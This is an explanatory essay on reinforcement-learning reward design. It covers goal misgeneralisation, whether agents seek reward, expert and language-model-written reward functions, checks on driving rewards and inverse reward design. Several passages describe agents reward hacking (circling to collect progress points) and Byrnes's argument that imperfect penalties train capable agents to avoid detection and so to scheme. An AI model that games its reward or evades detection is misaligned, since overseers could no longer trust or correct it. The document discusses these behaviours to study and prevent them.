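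The link between search and coherent goals is more doubtful. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by behaviour alone, and Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments don't demonstrate an internal optimiser. The coin agent may have had a habit of moving right. The difference hardly matters to someone standing in a robot's way, but an agent that plans, unlike one that follows a habit, could find new routes to a wrong objective.

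### Whether agents pursue reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that a trained agent usually doesn't want reward. An agent that wanted reward would reliably skip the task if it could get the reward anyway, rather than do the task unrewarded. Turner's argument concerns algorithms such as PPO, which use reward to strengthen whatever computations led to it. When a robot earns reward by putting rubbish in a bin, it is processing rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its responses to those. Even if the robot later learned that pressing a button delivers reward, it would have no particular reason to press it.

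Turner argues that selecting for high reward selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies it. If the goal is the only red object in the room, for example, training also selects for approaching red objects. This is Turner's answer to the common reply that training selects for high reward and so must produce agents that seek it. Turner also cites evolution, which selected for passing on genes but did not produce creatures that care mainly about doing so.

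The experiments above fit this view. The agent that followed the misleading bot could see its score falling, which would have given a reward-seeking agent a reason to stop, though the agent may not have known how to explore on its own. The circling boat doesn't contradict Turner either, because an agent can learn a behaviour that scores well without valuing the score.

Turner's argument is weaker for some agents than for others. *Physics of RL* describes a mathematical toy model in which more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, plausibly because reward is what all the tasks have in common. Turner has since come to think reward-seeking is more likely in language models, which are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning starts. The argument is strongest for agents such as a walking policy trained from random weights on one task, which has had no earlier training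 on text about reward.

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Steven Byrnes (2025) calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on an agent's outward actions and their results, as practically every penalty on a robot does. An agent that breaks a rule without getting caught avoids the penalty, just as one that follows the rule does. Because no detector is perfect, training reinforces avoiding detection consistently but following the rule only inconsistently, so Byrnes expects a capable agent to learn to avoid detection.

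One objection is that designers could stage opportunities to misbehave and penalize the agent whenever it takes one. Byrnes replies that a prisoner punished for failed escapes learns which escapes fail, and would still leave through an open gate. Another objection is that a rule without exceptions is simpler to learn than one with exceptions, but agents already learn rules with exceptions, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man unless they are blue.

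This argument concerns future systems that plan with foresight, and Byrnes offers no experiment to support it. A simple walking policy probably can't form a concept of being caught, but it could still exploit a blind spot in its bumper without one.

Byrnes suggests that rewards may also need to depend on what an agent is thinking, as human compassion seems to. For example, people can feel bad about suffering that nobody will ever blame them for. Making rewards depend on thoughts isn't enough by itself, because curiosity also depends on internal states and, in Byrnes's view, makes the problem worse.

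In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes connects the two failures called "proxy objective". Continued training fits an agent's motives more closely to the reward, including the reward's mistakes. Stopping early leaves motives that depend on what the agent happened to learn first. More practice in varied courtyards may teach the delivery robot to look for the door instead of going north, but it may also give the robot more chances to discover any blind spot in its bumper.

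## How designers test and correct a reward function

Most designers find faults like the blind spot in the bumper by trial and error. They write a reward, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does, then change the reward and repeat. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward function this way. In *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026), a team chose the robot's reward weights by checking how well it kept its speed and avoided collisions in simulation.

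### The agent that stayed at the water

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 experts, most of them PhD students, spend an hour designing a reward. The task, called Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can move, eat or drink, and an episode lasts 200 steps. The agent is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten. It can eat only at the food, and only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The true objective is for the agent to be not hungry on as many steps as possible.

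The experts wrote their rewards by giving a value to each of four states. Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy under each reward, so poor training could not affect the result. A reward failed if its best policy kept the agent fed for less than the maximum possible time. 17% of the rewards failed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, and 53% failed when they were in opposite corners.

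One of the failed rewards looks reasonable at first:

| State | Expert's value | True objective |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 | 0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | +0.3 | 0 |
| Fed but thirsty | −0.35 | 1 |
| Fed, not thirsty | +1 | 1 |

The expert had considered how good each state is by itself, but the agent maximises the sum of rewards over the whole episode. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on a grid of 4 by 4 squares. If the agent reaches the food without getting thirsty, it earns 2.7 points on the way. It then earns 10 points by eating for about ten steps and loses 9 points walking back thirsty. In total, it earns 3.7 points in 28 steps. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is thirsty on at most about a tenth of its steps, so it earns at least 0.17 points a step, or 4.8 points over 28 steps. The 3.7 points also assume a favourable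 trip, because 61% of the time the agent gets thirsty before it reaches the food. The best policy under this reward is therefore to stay at the water and never eat.

In the study, 83% of the experts judged states one by one like this, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. One expert said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but still gave that state +0.5. Of all the experts, 97% added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the true objective alone.

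Experts also fitted their rewards to the algorithm they were using. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on the experts' rewards with three standard algorithms. Of the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and chosen one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of the algorithms. In the most striking case they describe, the discarded reward kept the agent fed on 13.8% of training steps and the chosen one on 0.1%.

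This is a lenient test of overfitting, because a discarded reward has to win with only one algorithm out of three. A larger experiment by Booth and colleagues is more convincing. They trained agents on 5,196 rewards with a discount factor of 0.99, then again with 0.8, and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed during training. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In this task, a designer who changed the discount factor after tuning a reward would have to retune the reward. The task is one small grid world, so the effect may be weaker elsewhere.

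### Eight checks on driving rewards

A designer can catch many faults without training an agent. Knox and colleagues wrote eight checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 papers on self-driving cars. Failing any of the first four checks means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

| Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Does the reward guide behaviour without a safe shaping method? | Points for staying near the centre of the lane |
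| Does it rank two drives in the opposite order from nearly everyone? | Crashing halfway scores higher than staying parked |
| Does it accept more risk than people would? | Driving scores higher than staying parked even for a car that often crashes |
| Does the trained agent exploit a loophole? | Circling to collect points for progress |
| Does it leave out something that matters? | No term for passenger comfort |
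| Do two terms count the same outcome? | A collision penalty and a repair bill |
| Did the designer tune it by trial and error? | Changing weights until the car drives well |
| Does the published description leave anything out? | No discount factor or rule for ending an episode |

Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 papers, and arguably in two more. They studied ten papers in detail, eight of which used shaping. None of those eight separated the shaping from the true reward or gave a reason to think the shaping was safe, such as a potential-based form. Every team that described how it had designed its reward, eight in all, had used trial and error.

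A designer can test for a loophole by calculating the return of a recording that shows the unwanted behaviour. The designer then edits out that behaviour, changes as little else as possible and recalculates the return. If the original recording has the higher return, the reward probably encourages the behaviour.

Even a term that measures an outcome can be hard to write. If cars earn points for the share of the route they cover, a car that always stops halfway has the same average score as one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much rather ride in the second car.

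### How much risk a reward accepts

The second and third checks need only arithmetic. Suppose a 10-kilometre trip earns 10 points per kilometre, a crash loses c points and staying parked scores zero. A successful trip earns 100 points and a crash halfway scores 50 − c. If c is below 50, crashing halfway scores higher than staying parked. Knox and colleagues could calculate both scores for nine of the ten papers, and the crash scored higher in seven of those nine.

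The third check asks how often a car may crash before staying parked scores higher than driving. Let p be the chance that a trip succeeds. Driving and staying parked score the same when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

If c is 250, a crash halfway scores −200, so the equation becomes 0 = 100p − 200(1 − p) and p is 2/3. At that point, the car completes two trips for each crash. It covers 20 kilometres on those trips and another 5 before it crashes, which makes 25 kilometres per collision. In general,

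kilometres per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of trip

In this example, driving scores higher than parking only if the car goes more than c ÷ 10 kilometres between crashes, because the points it earns between two crashes must exceed the penalty, c. To set that threshold at 100,000 kilometres, a designer needs a penalty of a million points.

Knox and colleagues compared the nine published rewards with the crash rate of American drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group that crashes most often per kilometre. They multiplied this rate by 37 to estimate the rate for a legally drunk teenager. None of the rewards required safer driving than that. Even the strictest one scored driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. The comparison is rough, because the human figures count only collisions reported to the police and one of the rewards was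 for a racing video game, but these details are too small to explain a factor of 2,000.

Knox and colleagues argue that if a realistic penalty stops the car from learning, the designer should change the training method rather than understate the penalty. The untrained delivery robot had the same problem, because a collision penalty of 100 made standing still the better choice. The designer can begin with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves, so that the final reward reflects the risk people actually accept.

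Designers still need a way to determine the true value of each outcome. Knox and colleagues suggest measuring every outcome in money, which removes the need for separate weights. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million. If passengers valued each kilometre of travel at $1 and only travel and deaths counted, driving would score higher than staying parked only if the car averaged more than 11.6 million kilometres per death.

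### Comparing a reward with people's rankings

A failed check shows that a reward is wrong but not how far wrong it is. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some trajectories from best to worst, and a computer ranks the same trajectories by their return. The coefficient compares the two rankings one pair at a time:

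coefficient = (P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y is the number that tie only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

In their example, a successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. The fourth item is a car that succeeds on nine trips in ten and crashes on the tenth, for an average return of 4. The reward ranks this car above staying parked, but most people would rank it below. The rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. If a crash scored below −90, the coefficient would be 1.

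The coefficient counts every pair equally, however serious the disagreement. A value of 0.67 could reflect a minor disagreement about two good drives, but here it reflects a car that crashes on a tenth of its trips. A designer therefore needs to check which pairs disagree as well as the coefficient.

Calculating the coefficient doesn't require training an agent, so a designer can recalculate it after every change. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number doesn't change the coefficient, and neither does adding a potential-based shaping term, as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same conditions.

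Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty. The practitioners picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% with it. They also rated the work as less demanding with the coefficient (1.96 compared with 3.19 on a seven-point scale). However, the "expert" ranking used to compute the coefficient came from the true objective, so it contained no human mistakes. A real expert would also have needed time to produce the ranking.

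In a harder test, 11 practitioners set all eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*). Agents trained on rewards from the six who could see the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. With such small groups, both averages are very uncertain. Seeing the coefficient hardly reduced tuning, from an average of 50 adjustments to 44, so the researchers then trained reward models directly on people's comparisons.

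The number of comparisons a designer needs depends on the task. In Hungry Thirsty, 12 ranked trajectories, which make 66 pairs, gave nearly the same coefficients as 1,200 trajectories. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) used the coefficient to predict which rewards would train better drivers in a realistic racing game. The coefficient's predictions were clearly better than guessing only once they had about 100 comparisons.

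### Rewards written by language models

Language models can take over much of the trial and error. In *Eureka* (2023), an early example, a language model wrote several reward functions as code, and a computer trained a policy on each. The model then received the results, including how each term had changed during training, and wrote improved versions. The rewards matched or beat human-written ones on every task in one simulated set and on 15 of 20 in another that involved skilled hand movements.

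This search needs a separate task score to decide which reward is best, and anything missing from that score can also be missing from the reward. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) point out in *DrEureka* that a simulated robot can often score higher by straining its motors or moving unnaturally. The search therefore favours rewards without safety terms such as a torque penalty. Adding these terms afterwards with too much weight may make the robot too cautious to do its task. The researchers instead instructed the model to include terms for stability and smoothness from the start. *EvoNav* (2026) uses a similar instruction for navigation rewards, telling the model to keep existing safe-distance terms when it revises the code.

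On a real four-legged robot, the DrEureka policies walked 34% faster and 20% further than policies from a human-designed setup. The language model had also chosen how to vary the simulator's physics, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the safety instruction.

The Gran Turismo study suggests that a language model rarely omits safety terms when the request mentions good conduct. The researchers asked for a driver that would win races, obey the rules and show good sportsmanship. All 200 reward functions they examined had terms for collisions and for leaving the track. But a reward function can include a term and still give it too little weight. All ten final drivers stayed within limits on collision time and time off the track when a person commented on the best agent after each round, but only three of ten did when a language model supplied the comments.

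The 200 rewards came from the runs with human comments, so the failed drivers' rewards may have lacked some of these terms. Still, other evidence suggests that the weights were the problem. By changing only the weights, the researchers could make almost any of the 200 rewards correlate nearly perfectly with one that had trained an excellent driver. They retrained two weak drivers on such corrected rewards. Both finished higher, but one also collided more, so a near-perfect correlation with a good reward does not guarantee good driving. GPT-4o, which is now well out of date, wrote the rewards, and newer models may choose better weights.

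*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines how such rewards go wrong in grid puzzles. In one puzzle, DoorKey, an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One reward gave the agent 0.02 points for each step forward, so it walked in circles to collect them and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes. The human experts made much the same mistake in Hungry Thirsty, because the reward for a single step is harmless but the rewards for many steps add up. Other rewards contained errors about the simulator, such as confusing the numbers that stand for different actions.

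To repair the rewards, Wang and colleagues trained an agent for 500 episodes and ran automatic checks. If the average reward was above 0.5 but the agent succeeded less than 20% of the time, the program warned the language model that the agent might be collecting points without doing the task. The model could revise its reward up to three times before full training. The table shows how often the agents succeeded on two puzzles, using rewards by Claude Haiku 4.5 except in the first and last rows:

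| Reward | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Points for success only | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| Language model's first attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revised, given only the results | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revised, given the results and a list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revised, given the results, the list and a diagnosis | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Written by people | 100% | 29.2% |

Much of the improvement came from the general list of faults. The diagnosis seemed to help further, but results varied so widely between runs that this difference could be due to chance. In a stricter comparison, Wang and colleagues also gave three language models the list and a full description of the simulator for the first attempt. They tested each model on both puzzles, and none of the six differences between first attempts and revisions was statistically significant. Claude Opus 5 succeeded 91% and 84% of the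 time at the first attempt, so a capable model that knows the common faults in advance may leave little to correct.

The checks also raised false alarms. Simulated running tasks have no point that counts as success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero alongside average rewards of around 2,000. This mismatch triggered a reward hacking warning in every round, and the language model responded by removing useful terms. Replacing this check with one that tracked whether the return was rising or falling stopped the false warnings, but the revised rewards still did no better than the first attempts.

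### Treating the written reward as evidence

All these methods try to correct the reward before the agent uses it. Another approach is to build an agent that doesn't take its reward literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. The agent should interpret that evidence in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

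In one example, an engineer, Alice, writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it on grass and dirt. The robot later comes across lava, which her reward doesn't cover. If it follows the reward literally, it drives straight through the lava.

The method assumes that Alice chose a reward that works well in her test world. Formally, the chance that she would write a particular reward, if her true objective were w, is proportional to

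exp(β × average true return in the test world)

The average true return is the value, under w, of the behaviour that the written reward produces there. β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each of many possible true objectives is, given what Alice wrote.

Two possible objectives show what follows. Under one, lava is harmless, and under the other, crossing it costs 100 points. Alice's test world had no lava, so she would have written the same reward in either case, and her reward gives the robot no reason to favour one over the other. Suppose each step costs 1 point and the robot can cross the lava in 10 steps or go around in 16:

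| Possible true objective | Cross the lava | Go around |
|---|---|---|
| Lava is harmless | −10 | −16 |
| Lava costs 100 points | −110 | −16 |

If the two are equally likely, crossing averages −60 and the robot should go around. A robot that maximised the average would still cross if it estimated the chance of harm at below 6%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore add risk-averse planning, which gives more weight to the bad possibilities. In their simulated grid worlds, the robot avoided lava even when it had no lava detector and had to recognise unfamiliar terrain from raw sensor readings.

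The method can also help when two measurements agree in training but not later. In one test, one sensor read some squares as grass and another read them as the target. The literal robot went to those squares, while the cautious one went to a target on which both sensors agreed. A delivery robot with a bumper and a camera could likewise treat a route as risky if only the bumper reports no contact.

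Such a robot may avoid anything new, including a harmless doormat, unless someone gives it more information. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the calculation also requires the robot to know the written reward, the other rewards the designer could have written and how it would behave under each. Considering all those alternatives exactly is usually impossible, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximations. They also assume that the true objective is a weighted sum of features.

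A more basic limit is that inverse reward design assumes the designer wants whatever behavior the reward produces in the test world. Booth and colleagues see their results as support for the method, because many experts' rewards worked in some layouts and failed in others. But 17% failed even in the easy layouts. If the delivery robot's designer sets the collision penalty at 20 and tests the robot in a crowded courtyard, the robot pushes through the crowd. Inverse reward design would then treat this as evidence that the designer doesn't much mind collisions.

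Knox and colleagues add that nobody can fully check an inferred reward without already knowing the true objective. They suggest applying their own checks to inferred rewards too.

### Measuring the outcome separately

Designers should measure what they want and record it separately from the return, whoever or whatever writes the reward. Knox and colleagues recommend reporting the true return and the shaped return side by side. Of the driving papers with shaped rewards that they examined in detail, most compared policies by other measures, such as collisions, and didn't report the return. When a car in such a paper crashes often, a reader can't tell whether the reward encouraged crashing or the car hadn't learned to maximise it.

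With both numbers, the designer can narrow down the cause:

| Written return | True measures | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Good | No fault visible in these tests |
| High | Poor | The reward is wrong |
| Low | Poor | The agent hasn't learned, or has learned the wrong objective |
| Low | Good | The reward penalises something harmless |

For the delivery robot, the true measures might be parcels delivered, delivery times and collisions. The designer should count collisions with a camera or a human observer, because a log from the front bumper would miss the same collisions that the reward misses. It also helps to total each reward term separately, because a robot's overall return can rise even as its collision penalties grow, if it earns enough extra reward for progress.

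The separate measures can also have gaps. For example, safety and alert rate did not measure how often the first version of ACAS X reversed its advice. The Gran Turismo researchers recorded time in contact with other cars as a sign of poor sportsmanship, but found they also had to record time off the track because some agents gained places by taking illegal shortcuts.

Heavy tuning may also fit the weights to quirks of the test courtyard, so the designer should hold back some courtyards and measures for a final check.

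The final test must also be long enough to reveal rare events. The designer would need about 3,000 trips without a collision to be 95% confident that the true collision rate is below one in a thousand.
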